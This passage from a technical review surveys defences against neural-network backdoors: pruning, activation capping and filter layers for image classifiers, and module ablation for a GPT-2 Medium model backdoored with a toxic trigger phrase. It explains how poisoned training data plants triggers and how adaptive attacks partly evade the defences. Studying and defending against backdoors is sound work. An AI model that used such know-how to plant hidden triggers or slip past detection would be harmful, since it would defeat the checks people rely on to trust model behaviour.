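$$\text{PCS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y'_j\neq \hat y_j\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of images in the batch, and $\hat y_j$ and $\hat y'_j$ are the predictions for image $j$ before and after pruning. Pruning based on a triggered image tends to zero the trigger's channels. This disables the backdoor for the other triggered images too, so their predictions change, as do those of some clean images. Pruning based on a clean image zeroes channels that the backdoor does not depend on, so fewer predictions change. With ten triggered images in a batch of 100, disabling the backdoor can add up to 0.10 to the score. TTBD treats the six images with the highest scores as triggered.

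Guan and colleagues also tried an existing detector, TeCo. It corrupts an image in several ways and records how severe each kind of corruption must be to change the prediction. This severity tends to be similar across kinds of corruption for clean images and to vary more for triggered ones.

### Measuring a channel's contribution with Shapley values

The second stage estimates how much each channel contributes to the attack. Zeroing channels one at a time could miss channels that back each other up. Suppose channels $a$ and $b$ both carry the trigger, and either is enough for the attack to succeed. Removing either one alone leaves the attack success rate at 100%, so neither appears to matter.

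The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, avoids this problem by averaging a channel's contribution over all possible combinations of the other channels. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ channels, and let $V(S)$ be the network's performance when only the channels in $S$ are active. The Shapley value of channel $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}P_S\,\big[V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\big]\qquad P_S=\frac{(n-s-1)!\,s!}{(n-1)!}$$

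where $s$ is the number of channels in $S$. In the example, adding $a$ to an empty network increases the ASR from 0 to 1, and adding it when $b$ is already active changes nothing. The two cases have equal weight, so $a$ has a Shapley value of ½, and so does $b$.

The number of combinations doubles with every extra channel, so an exact calculation is impossible for a real network. Guan and colleagues use an equivalent form, an average over random orders $\pi$:

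$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V(S^i_\pi\cup\{i\})-V(S^i_\pi)\big]$$

Here $S^i_\pi$ is the set of channels that come after $i$ in the order. To estimate the average, they remove the channels in a random order and record the change in performance at each step. Performance usually drops to near zero after a few removals, so they stop there and start again with a new order. They find that 40 repetitions are enough.

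TTBD calculates two Shapley values for each channel. One uses the ASR on the six selected images, and the other uses accuracy on the whole batch. Nobody has labelled these images, so both calculations treat the model's original predictions as the correct labels. For accuracy, TTBD averages the size of each change and ignores its sign:

$$\hat\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big|V(S^i_\pi\cup\{i\})-V(S^i_\pi)\big|$$

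Without this step, a channel that raises accuracy in some combinations and lowers it in others could average out near zero and look unimportant. TTBD then prunes only channels that rank among the highest for the attack and among the lowest for accuracy. The second condition protects channels that clean images need, including some that rank high for the attack only because DDP selected a clean image by mistake.

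### Why triggered images make the search more precise

Clean images let a defender identify the channels that normal classification does not need, but not the channels that carry the trigger. With triggered images, the defender can directly measure each channel's effect on the attack, and TTBD can remove a backdoor by pruning only a small share of the channels.

*Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (2021), by the same lead author, describes the method most comparable to TTBD. It also ranks neurons by their Shapley value for the ASR, but works without real triggered images. It uses clean data to reconstruct a likely trigger, adds that trigger to clean images, prunes the highest-ranked neurons and then fine-tunes the network. When Guan and colleagues compared the two methods on five attacks, the earlier one reduced the ASR to about 2% for BadNets, which adds a small patch, and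 WaNet, which warps the image, but left it at 89% to 97% for the other three. TTBD reduced the ASR to below 3% on all five. Guan and colleagues attribute the difference to inaccurate reconstructions of the trigger.

### How well TTBD worked

Guan and colleagues tested TTBD against seven attacks, with triggers that included patches, faint overlays, warps and patterns that differed from image to image. The tests covered three network architectures and three datasets, though not every combination. The datasets were CIFAR-10 (10 classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). The table gives averages over the attacks in each test, and the clean accuracies are for TTBD with DDP.

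| Dataset and network | Attacks | Clean accuracy before / after TTBD | ASR before | ASR, Fine-Pruning | ASR, TTBD with TeCo | ASR, TTBD with DDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 | 7 | 92.3% / 89.7% | 88.2% | 66.1% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 7 | 89.9% / 87.6% | 85.4% | 83.1% | 65.6% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet161 | 5 | 83.7% / 80.0% | 88.3% | 69.2% | 31.0% | 3.5% |
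| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet18 | 5 | 67.8% / 65.2% | 91.5% | 60.5% | 13.9% | 1.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, PreAct-ResNet18 | 6 | 54.3% / 50.1% | 99.0% | 87.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

With DDP, the ASR was below 9% in all 30 cases. Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points on average, but by 10 points in the worst case, a Tiny-ImageNet model whose trigger varied from image to image. Guan and colleagues suggest that the Tiny-ImageNet networks have fewer redundant channels. Fine-tuning on clean images could restore some of the lost accuracy, but TTBD has no reliably clean images. Fine-tuning on the images it classifies as clean, with the model's own predictions as labels, could preserve the backdoor if even a few of those images contained triggers.

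Fine-Pruning and Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) both had access to 5% of the clean training data. ANP removes channels whose weights are unusually sensitive to small changes. Its average ASR ranged from 2.3% on DenseNet161 to 46.1% on Tiny-ImageNet. On DenseNet161, ANP reduced the ASR slightly more than TTBD did, but its clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower.

The researchers did not report recovery accuracy, so it is unclear how many triggered images the repaired models classified correctly. The backdoor may also still be present in the weights even when the ASR is low.

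### Detection errors and the share of triggered images

TTBD depends heavily on its first stage, which detects triggered images, and less on its second, which ranks channels by their Shapley values. On VGG19, TeCo detected triggered images no better than chance, and using it left the attack success rate (ASR) above 80% for five of the seven attacks. On PreAct-ResNet18, selecting images at random gave an average ASR of 65.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 8.6 points. Keeping DDP as the detector but ranking channels by their activation instead of their Shapley values gave an ASR of 16.4%.

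However, detection does not have to be perfect. In one VGG19 test, only five of the 100 images contained the trigger, so if DDP selected six images as usual, at least one of them was clean. The average ASR was still 2.8%, compared with 1.7% when 20 images contained the trigger. Clean accuracy was 87.0% with five triggered images and 87.7% with 20. Batch size also had little effect. With 10% of the images triggered, the ASR was 2.6% for a batch of 50 and 2.1% for a batch of 200.

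TTBD performed worse when triggered images were rare. Guan and colleagues simulated traffic in which only 1% of images were triggered and some batches had none. They pooled 20 batches and used both detectors together. On PreAct-ResNet18, the average ASR fell to 5.7%, but clean accuracy dropped from 92.3% to 84.5%, about three times the loss in the standard test.

The backdoor keeps working until enough triggered images arrive. In the standard test, the attacker sends ten triggered images before the repair begins. If the pooled batches have 100 images each, about 20 triggered images get through first. That may be acceptable for a service that sorts photographs, but a vehicle could crash after misreading one stop sign.

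Starting the repair too early is also risky, because TTBD selects the six images with the highest DDP scores even if the batch contains no triggered ones. Guan and colleagues do not report what happens to a model repaired with such a batch. The closest evidence is the test with randomly selected images, which suggests that the model would lose substantial clean accuracy and gain little protection. An operator therefore needs some other reason to suspect an attack before pruning.

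### Ranking filters by the size of their weights

Magnitude-based neuron pruning (MNP), by Li and colleagues, searches the weights for the backdoor and needs only clean images. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights the network does not need, so a filter with large weights should contribute a lot to the network's performance. A filter that serves the backdoor needs extra weights for the trigger, so its weights are larger than expected from its contribution to clean accuracy.

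MNP uses this mismatch to give each filter a mask value $m_i$ between 0 and 1. In simplified form, it looks for the values that minimise

$$L_{\text{clean}}(m)+\lambda\sum_i w_i\,m_i$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss on clean images, $w_i$ measures the size of filter $i$'s weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Keeping a large filter is expensive, so its mask value falls unless clean images need it.

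Some attacks use filters with small weights, which this penalty alone can miss. MNP therefore copies the network and trains the copy to perform badly on clean images. This shrinks the filters that clean images use and makes the backdoor's filters easier to find. MNP then finds the mask on this copy. It also calculates a second mask on the original network, giving higher values to filters that are important for clean accuracy. It adds the two masks together and removes the filters with the lowest totals from the original network. Li and colleagues removed 30 filters from each model.

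With 1% of CIFAR-10's clean training images, MNP reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) over ten attacks from 99.4% to 4.0%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.9% to 92.2%, going by the published results for each attack. Fine-Pruning left an average ASR of 60.2% in the same tests. MNP was weakest against DFST, an attack that manipulates the network's internal features, leaving an ASR of 20.4%.

The amount of poisoned training data also mattered. In most of these tests, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training set. When the attacker poisoned only 250 images with a BadNets patch, the ASR after MNP was 10.4% and clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points. With 5,000 poisoned images, the ASR was 0.5% and clean accuracy hardly changed. Strong results against heavily poisoned models may therefore overstate how well MNP would work against an attacker who poisons fewer images.

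### Newer results on pruning

Progress since Fine-Pruning looks smaller in broad comparisons than in papers that introduce a new method. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* reports 122,236 experiments on 16 defences, and none of the later pruning methods it tested improved on Fine-Pruning's median results overall. Fine-Pruning had a low median attack success rate but failed badly in many cases, which may help explain its much worse averages in other papers. The comparison did not include TTBD or MNP.

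The same team later developed Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS), which tries to compensate for the lack of triggered images. IMS learns two opposing masks. One removes the channels that seem to carry the backdoor, and the other keeps those channels but removes some that clean images need. Both leave a shared set of channels untouched. IMS then creates changes to clean images that cause the same wrong prediction in the original network and in the network with the second mask applied. It uses these changes in place of the unknown trigger to improve the first mask.

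Dunnett and colleagues tested IMS on 288 combinations of attack, dataset, architecture and poisoning rate. The table gives median results with 2 and 100 clean images per class. The recovery shortfall is how far accuracy on triggered images remains below the model's original clean accuracy, as a percentage of that accuracy. The table includes FT-SAM, a fine-tuning method, for comparison.

| Method | Relative loss of clean accuracy (2 / 100 images) | ASR (2 / 100 images) | Recovery shortfall (2 / 100 images) |
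|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 3.2% / 0.4% | 29.5% / 12.4% | 66.5% / 36.7% |
| ANP | 0.0% / 0.0% | 51.4% / 16.7% | 65.8% / 56.9% |
| IMS | 17.3% / 6.5% | 5.6% / 4.2% | 38.9% / 21.2% |
| FT-SAM | 19.0% / 0.0% | 4.6% / 3.3% | 55.3% / 15.5% |

IMS stopped the attack more often than the older pruning methods and recovered more correct labels, but it reduced accuracy on clean images more. It recovered labels better than FT-SAM when very few clean images were available, but FT-SAM did better on all three measures with 100 images per class. IMS also worked best when its stand-in triggers pushed images towards the attacker's real target class, so the quality of those triggers seems to matter.

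Dunnett and colleagues also tried IMS on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. These networks have no convolutional channels in their main layers, so the researchers masked individual coordinates of the internal vectors instead. With 100 clean images per class, the median ASR was 4.9% for BadNets and 0.1% for an attack that subtly reduces the image's colour range. The median was still 67.3% for an attack that uses a different trigger for each image.

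Average clean accuracy can also hide large losses in individual classes. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy on each class before and after repair. On a CIFAR-100 model with a BadNets backdoor, Fine-Pruning reduced overall clean accuracy by only 0.55 points, but the worst-affected class lost 16 points. ANP reduced overall accuracy by 1.91 points, while accuracy on the attacker's target class fell by 52 points. Because CIFAR-100 has 100 equally large classes, a 52-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.52 points. Guan and colleagues report only overall clean accuracy for TTBD, so its average losses of 2 to 4 points could include much larger losses in a few classes.

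## Capping and filtering activations in image classifiers

Pruning works poorly when a channel responds to both the trigger and a feature used to classify clean images. If the trigger activates the channel more strongly than clean images do, a cap can remove only the excess activation and keep the channel in use.

### Why triggers produce large activations

*MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) explains why such an excess is likely. Photographs of birds differ in species, pose and lighting, so no single detail identifies all of them. But a trigger looks much the same in every poisoned example, so the network overfits to it. Some neurons respond to the trigger with abnormally large activations, which raise the target class's score while the other classes' scores fall.

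The margin measures the combined effect. If $f_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ on image $x$, the margin of that class is

$$m_c(x)=f_c(x)-\max_{k\neq c}f_k(x)$$

The network chooses the class with a positive margin, and a larger margin means a more confident choice.

A simple linear classifier shows why a trigger needs a large effect. Let $f_c(x)=w_c\cdot x$, and suppose that training gives every example a margin of at least $\tau$. Take an image $x$ from class $s$ and a trigger $v$ that the attacker adds to it to get the target class $t$. Training then ensures that

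$$w_s\cdot x-w_t\cdot x\ge\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad w_t\cdot(x+v)-w_s\cdot(x+v)\ge\tau$$

Adding the two inequalities gives

$$w_t\cdot v-w_s\cdot v\ge 2\tau$$

The trigger has to cancel the true class's lead and then give the target class a lead, so it must shift the scores by at least twice the margin of an ordinary example.

This argument concerns margins, and a trigger could produce a large margin by raising many channels slightly, without a large value in any one of them. Capping each channel would then remove little.

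Large margins can also have causes other than a backdoor. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023), in *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 images in which the most common class had 100 times as many examples as the rarest. Capping the network's activations, using an objective designed for class imbalance, raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 73.4% to 81.0%. Excessive activations are therefore a sign of overfitting in general, so finding them does not prove that a model has a backdoor.

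### Learning the caps

The first method from this group, Maximum-Margin Backdoor Mitigation (MMBM), caps each channel separately, setting the caps as low as possible while keeping the class scores on clean images close to their original values. With 20 clean images per class, MMBM reduced the ASR of a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 1.8%.

It failed against a faint chessboard pattern spread over the whole image, where the attack success rate was still 99.5%. Wang and colleagues found that this pattern raised internal activations only slightly above their levels on clean images.

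The next method, Maximum-Margin Activation Clipping (MMAC), limits the margins directly. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, start with a network of $L$ layers $h_1,\dots,h_L$ and cap the outputs of all but the last:

$$\bar f(x;Z)=h_L\big(\bar h_{L-1}(\cdots\bar h_1(x;z_1)\cdots;z_{L-1})\big)$$

Here $\bar h_l$ is layer $l$ with its outputs capped at $z_l$, and $Z$ is the full set of caps. All locations in a channel share one cap. The defender learns only $Z$ and leaves the weights unchanged.

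The caps minimise an objective with two terms. With $D$ for the clean images, $Y$ for the classes and $\bar m_c$ for the margin in the capped network, it is

$$\frac{1}{|D|\,|Y|}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{c\in Y}\big[\bar f_c(x;Z)-f_c(x)\big]^2+\frac{\lambda}{|Y|}\sum_{c\in Y}\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\bar m_c(x_{jc})$$

The first term keeps the class scores on clean images close to the original ones. Scores carry more information than labels, because they also record how strongly the network favours each of the other classes. The second term penalises the largest margins that any input can produce. The images $x_{jc}$ are artificial, and the defender finds them in alternation with the caps:

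1. Hold the caps fixed. For each class, start from $J$ random images and adjust their pixels to make the margin as large as possible.
2. Hold these images fixed and adjust the caps to reduce the objective.
3. Increase $\lambda$ if the capped network still classifies at least 95% of the clean images correctly, and reduce it otherwise.

MMAC searches every class, so the defender doesn't need to know the trigger, its target, or whether the model has a backdoor. It is slower than MMBM, taking about 274 seconds for one CIFAR-10 network compared with 25 seconds.

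The defender needs 50 clean images per class, or 500 in total for CIFAR-10. The published tables list only the figure 50, but Wang and colleagues make clear in their companion paper that it is per class.

### Comparing the original and capped networks

A cap leaves part of the trigger's effect in place, and that part may still be enough to change the answer. The Maximum-Margin Defense Framework (MMDF) deals with this by running both networks on every input. If $c^*$ is the original network's answer, MMDF calculates how much the caps reduce its margin:

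$$S(x)=m_{c^*}(x)-\bar m_{c^*}(x)$$

The defender calculates $S$ for the clean images and fits a normal distribution to the values. MMDF flags a new input if its value is so high that only 0.5% of clean images should exceed it. For flagged inputs, it rules out $c^*$ and then uses the capped network's prediction. For all other inputs, it keeps the original network's prediction. The version in the companion paper also flags any input for which the two networks predict different classes.

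In the two-class example from the first section, the cap lowered B's score on the faint triggered image of class A from 6.4 to 3.4 and changed nothing on clean images. A's score was 3, so the model still misclassified the image as B, but by a margin of 0.4 instead of 3.4. MMDF would flag the image, rule out B and classify it as A.

When MMDF flags an image, it rules out the original network's answer. If the image was clean and the network had classified it correctly, the new answer is therefore wrong. If MMDF misses a triggered image, the original answer stands, which is usually the attacker's target.

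### Results on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on six attacks. "Blend" mixes the BadNet patch faintly into the image, and the input-aware attack generates a different trigger for each image. Each cell in the table gives the ASR followed by the recovery accuracy, both in percent. The last row gives clean accuracy on models without a backdoor.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | MMBM | MMAC | MMDF |
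|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 99.3 / 0.6 | 55.5 / 19.3 | 81.8 / 14.2 | 26.2 / 52.1 | 0.45 / 67.4 |
| BadNet | 99.4 / 0.6 | 86.5 / 10.9 | 1.5 / 86.5 | 2.2 / 83.6 | 0.09 / 86.0 |
| Blend | 95.1 / 4.7 | 84.4 / 14.5 | 3.5 / 86.9 | 4.0 / 85.2 | 1.2 / 86.9 |
| WaNet | 96.3 / 3.5 | 0.37 / 83.0 | 9.9 / 78.2 | 4.2 / 84.2 | 2.7 / 85.0 |
| Input-aware | 94.3 / 5.5 | 4.1 / 86.0 | 1.6 / 79.8 | 1.7 / 81.9 | 3.4 / 80.8 |
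| Clean-label | 94.1 / 5.7 | 13.8 / 74.6 | 1.8 / 85.8 | 1.7 / 85.8 | 0.01 / 86.8 |
| No attack (clean accuracy) | 91.4 | 90.6 | 88.7 | 87.5 | 89.0 |

Capping stopped the backdoor in five of the six attacks and usually restored the correct label. In those five, MMAC recovered 82% to 86% of triggered images, not far below the models' accuracy on clean images. MMBM did about as well on most of these attacks and slightly better on BadNet. Limiting margins directly helped most against the chessboard trigger and WaNet.

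MMAC's average chessboard ASR was 26.2%, with a standard deviation of 36.5 points, so it must have repaired some networks almost completely and left others badly exposed. MMDF reduced the average to 0.45%, but its recovery accuracy was 67.4%, so about a third of the triggered images were still misclassified. Once MMDF flags an image, the attack can hardly succeed, because MMDF rules out the target class.

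MMDF was also worse than MMAC against the input-aware trigger, with an ASR of 3.4% compared with 1.7%, presumably because MMDF missed some triggered images and kept the original answers for them.

On a model without a backdoor, MMAC lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and MMDF by 2.4. MMDF changes an answer only after flagging the image, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 2.4% of the clean images, nearly five times the intended 0.5%. Wang and colleagues warn that a small clean set gives only a rough estimate of the normal distribution.

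The Fine-Pruning results are harder to interpret. Fine-Pruning had 500 clean images per class, ten times as many as MMAC, but still left high ASRs for three attacks. The MMAC paper says that Fine-Pruning does not change the weights, whereas Wang and colleagues describe it in the MMBM tests as pruning followed by fine-tuning. Fine-Pruning raised the clean-image accuracy of the network attacked with the blended patch from 91.6% to 92.8%, which suggests that the researchers did fine-tune it.

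### Attackers who know about the caps

Wang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence, controlled the training and had the defender's clean images. Across four settings, the ASR after MMAC ranged from 2.5% to 53.1%. The strongest attack reduced the model's clean accuracy to 77.8% before any defence, which a buyer would probably notice. A milder version kept clean accuracy at 88.7% and achieved an ASR of 15.8%. MMDF held the ASR below 6% in every setting.

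These tests used the BadNet patch, which greatly raises activations unless the attacker prevents it. They do not show what a knowledgeable attacker could do with a trigger like the chessboard, which partly evades the caps even without being designed to. When the attack applied to only one source class, the chessboard had an ASR of 58.0% after MMAC and 4.6% after MMDF.

The chessboard pattern was also the hardest trigger to neutralise on other datasets, where the defender had five clean images per class. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, the pattern's average attack success rate (ASR) was 19.1% after MMAC and 18.0% after MMDF, with standard deviations above 30 points. The BadNet patch's ASR there was about 0.1% or less. The accuracy of unattacked traffic-sign models on clean images fell from 94.9% to about 90% with either method.

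### UNIT: tightening the bound on each neuron

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UNIT*, also cap activations, but their method is closer to MMBM than to MMAC. It has no search for large margins. Instead, it minimises the classification loss on clean images plus a penalty on the size of the caps:

$$L_{\text{clean}}(\sigma)+\alpha\lVert\sigma\rVert_1$$

where $\sigma$ is the set of caps and $\lVert\sigma\rVert_1$ is the sum of their sizes.

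Each cap starts at the neuron's mean activation on clean images plus four standard deviations, which leaves nearly all clean activations unchanged. The defender chooses an acceptable loss of accuracy, 2 points by default, and sets aside a fifth of the clean images to measure it. After each step, UNIT doubles $\alpha$ if the accuracy loss is within the limit and halves it otherwise. It keeps the tightest caps that met the limit. The process needs about 50 steps and takes about 20 seconds.

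Learning a separate cap for each neuron is much better than applying one statistical rule to all of them. Cheng and colleagues compared the two on DFST, an attack that gives images a sunshine effect. The backdoored model had a clean accuracy of 92.3% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.8%.

| Caps | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Mean plus 3.5 standard deviations for every neuron | About 90% | About 20% |
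| Mean plus 1.5 standard deviations for every neuron | About 40% | About 4% |
| UNIT | 91.6% | 4.0% |

A uniform rule strict enough to stop the attack also cuts off activations needed to classify clean images. UNIT can set looser caps on the neurons that produce those activations and tighter caps on the others.

With 2,500 clean images, or 5% of CIFAR-10's training set, UNIT reduced the average ASR over 14 attacks from 98.4% to 3.2%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.3% to 91.8%. SEAM, which retrains the model, was the best of the seven other defences in the main comparison, with an average ASR of 8.1%. Cheng and colleagues did not test MMBM, MMAC or the chessboard trigger. They measured only clean accuracy and ASR, so it is unclear how many triggered images UNIT classified correctly.

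UNIT was weakest on Adap-Blend, an attack designed to make triggered and clean images look similar inside the network. UNIT reduced the attack's ASR from 82.8% to 15.0%. With only 50 clean images, the ASR was 58.6%, although the average over all 14 attacks was still 8.4%. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that UNIT falls short against two recent clean-label attacks, NARCISSUS and COMBAT, and suggest that these change the activations too subtly. Against attackers who tried to evade the caps with a BadNets-style trigger, the ASR after UNIT never exceeded 4.4%.

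The same method worked on a vision transformer when the researchers capped the outputs of its attention layers. The attack success rate of a BadNets trigger fell from 100% to 5.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.2%.

### The neural polarizer: filtering combinations of channels

A cap treats each channel separately, so it can miss a trigger that raises many channels a little. A filter that acts on combinations of channels could remove the pattern they form together. In *Neural Polarizer* (2023), Zhu, Wei and colleagues add such a filter to the backdoored network as a single new layer, usually near the end, and train only that layer. The method is named after optical polarisers, which let through light waves of some orientations and block others.

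At each location in the image grid, the layer takes the vector of channel values $u$ and replaces it with

$$u'=Au+b$$

In practice, the layer consists of a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at one location, followed by batch normalisation, which rescales them. If the trigger adds a particular combination of channels, a suitable matrix $A$ can remove that combination and keep the rest. The layer can also zero a channel if one row of $A$ and the matching entry of $b$ are set to zero. Setting that entry of $b$ to the channel's mean instead holds the channel at its mean. The layer cannot cap a channel, because a cap is not linear.

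The defender knows neither the trigger nor its target, so training the layer requires substitutes for both. For a clean image $x$ with label $y$, the substitute target $y'$ is the wrong class that the network currently considers most likely. The inner optimisation finds a small change to the image that pushes the network towards $y'$:

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}L\big(\hat f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y'\big)$$

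Here $\hat f_\theta$ is the network with the new layer, $\theta$ is that layer's parameters and $\rho$ limits the size of the change. The outer optimisation then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce

$$\lambda_1L\big(\hat f_\theta(x),y\big)-\lambda_2\log\big(1-s_{y'}(x+\delta^*)\big)+\lambda_3L_b\big(\hat f_\theta(x+\delta^*),y\big)$$

where $s_{y'}$ is the probability of the substitute target. The first term preserves accuracy on clean images. The second makes the altered image less likely to receive the label $y'$, and the third makes it more likely to receive its true label. The loss $L_b$ also penalises the most likely wrong class. Training repeats the two steps, with new changes to the images each time.

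The altered images are essential against some attacks. When Zhu and colleagues trained the layer on clean images alone, the attack success rate was 1.2% for BadNets but 99.6% for a blended trigger. Training with the full objective reduced the blended trigger's success rate to 0.4%.

With 2,500 clean images from CIFAR-10, the neural polarizer reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) over eight attacks from 95.2% to 1.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR fell from 89.9% to 2.2%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 56.5% to 50.5%. With only 50 clean images from CIFAR-10, the ASR on three attacks ranged from 0.2% to 10.8%. Against attackers who knew the defence, the ASR was between 3.9% and 5.2%.

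Comparing these figures with those for MMAC or UNIT is risky, as the results for Fine-Pruning show. Against a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10, Fine-Pruning left an ASR of 86.5% in the MMAC paper, 3.5% in the UNIT paper and 0.8% in the neural polarizer paper. Differences in set-up can therefore change the ASR by far more than the small gaps between the newer methods.

### Using the network's answer to choose the filter

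The neural polarizer depends on a good guess at the attacker's target class. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the Trojan attack. Training against the real target steadily removed the backdoor, but training against a wrong target failed, and with random targets the attack success rate fluctuated during training.

When an attack succeeds on a deployed model, the backdoored network predicts the attack's target class. The class-conditional version therefore treats the original network's prediction as the target. During training, the defender prepares the filter for every class as a possible target. When an image arrives, the original network classifies it first, and the filtered network, set for the predicted class, then gives the final answer. This takes two passes, but the layers before the filter produce the same values both times, so an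 efficient implementation would repeat only the later ones.

The researchers built three versions. The first has a separate filter for each class, the second has a single filter that receives the class as an extra channel, and the third uses the class to adjust each channel's weight, in the style of a transformer's attention mechanism. The table compares them with the original method. Clean accuracy and ASR are averages over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, calculated from the published results.

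| Version | Clean accuracy | ASR | Training time on Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.1% | 98.1% | None |
| Original neural polarizer | 90.7% | 1.7% | 7 minutes |
| Separate filter for each class | 91.8% | 1.2% | 8.4 hours |
| Class as an extra channel | 91.7% | 1.4% | 7 minutes |
| Class-based attention | 91.8% | 0.5% | 9 minutes |

Knowing the likely target improved both measures. The largest gain was on the Trojan attack, where the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 6.5% with the original method to 0.01% with class-based attention. Separate filters take a long time to train on Tiny ImageNet because it has 200 classes. With only 50 clean images from CIFAR-10, class-based attention still held the average ASR to 3.5%, but clean accuracy fell to 88.9%.

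Zhu and colleagues prove that training the filter lowers an upper limit on the attack's success, as long as the trigger changes the image by no more than $\rho$. That condition excludes some ordinary triggers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a 3×3 patch on a colour image can change it by up to $\sqrt{27}\approx5.2$, but the researchers set $\rho$ to 3 for CIFAR-10. The filter still worked against patches, which the proof does not explain.

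The filter can also serve as a detector, much like MMDF. If the original and filtered networks classify an image differently, the system flags it. Across eight attacks, it caught 99.7% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 5.5% of clean ones.

### How far this counts as avoiding retraining

Zhu and colleagues write that their method works "without requiring model retraining". The original weights do stay fixed, and the operator can restore the original model by removing the new layer. But the defender still has to train that layer, which requires labelled clean images and enough access to calculate gradients through the network. They also have to choose where to put the layer, and in the original tests, placing it too early reduced accuracy.

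MMAC and UNIT also need gradients, but they learn far fewer parameters than a neural polarizer. For a layer with 512 channels, MMAC learns 512 caps, each of which can only reduce an activation. A neural polarizer in the same place has a matrix of more than 262,000 weights and can produce combinations of channel values that the network never produced before. The polarizer leaves the deployed model's weights unchanged, but using it is better described as training a small add-on than as freezing features.

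## Replacing modules and attention heads in language models

Transformers have no convolutional channels, so researchers looking for backdoors in language models began with larger components, the MLPs and attention heads. A defender can overwrite the outputs of these components while the model runs.

An early attempt is *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters, 24 layers) on passages from books. In 3% of the passages, they inserted a three-word trigger such as "albert and james" and replaced a later sentence with a highly toxic one. They also trained three-layer toy models on strings of positive and negative words, so that a trigger word switches their output from positive to negative.

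Their attack success rate (ASR) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that an output is toxic, averaged over triggered prompts, which differs from the usual definition. The backdoored GPT-2 Medium had an ASR of 0.29, compared with 0.03 on prompts without the trigger, so the backdoor was fairly weak.

### Ranking modules by overwriting them

Lamparth and Reuel ranked modules mainly by mean ablation, replacing each module's output on triggered prompts with its average output on text without the trigger. If replacing a module's output lowers toxicity, the module's response to the trigger probably matters to the backdoor.

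Causal patching, which resembles clamping, replaces a module's output with its output from a clean run instead of an average. In the toy models, this removed almost all negative words, apparently because the copied values disrupted the whole model, so it gave little information about which modules mattered. Mean ablation was more informative. Overwriting any one of the three MLPs stopped the trigger from producing negative words, while overwriting the second layer's attention module made negative words more common.

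The results for GPT-2 Medium were less clear-cut. The table gives the ASR after mean ablation of one module at a time.

| Layer | Attention module overwritten | MLP overwritten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Removing the first-layer modules produced the zero in the first row, but the model also stopped writing coherent text, so this is not a repair. Among the remaining modules, the early MLPs mattered most, and modules after layer 8 had little effect. Overwriting the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together reduced the ASR to 0.12, barely lower than the ASR from overwriting the layer 3 MLP alone.

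### A low-rank substitute for an MLP

Instead of a fixed average, Lamparth and Reuel also tried a substitute that responds to the input, but only along a few directions. They collected the module's outputs on a set of texts, subtracted the mean and used principal component analysis to find the directions $a_1,\dots,a_r$ along which the outputs varied most. The substitute takes the incoming vector $h$ and returns

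$$f(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,(a_i\cdot h)\,a_i$$

The term $a_i\cdot h$ measures how far $h$ points along direction $a_i$, and the factor $\sigma_i$ sets how strongly the substitute pushes the residual stream along that direction. The factors $\sigma_i$ are the only numbers left to adjust. On triggered inputs to a toy model with one direction, reducing the factor to 0.6 times its fitted value lowered the share of negative words among the top ten predictions from 35% to zero, while raising it to 1.1 times that value increased the share to 42%.

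In GPT-2 Medium, they replaced the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with substitutes that used two directions each.

| Treatment of the two MLPs | ASR | Toxicity without the trigger | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.03 | 3.25 |
| Mean ablation | 0.12 | 0.01 | 3.34 |
| Substitutes tuned to restore the backdoor | 0.19 | 0.01 | 3.35 |
| Substitutes tuned to weaken it | 0.07 | 0.01 | 3.34 |

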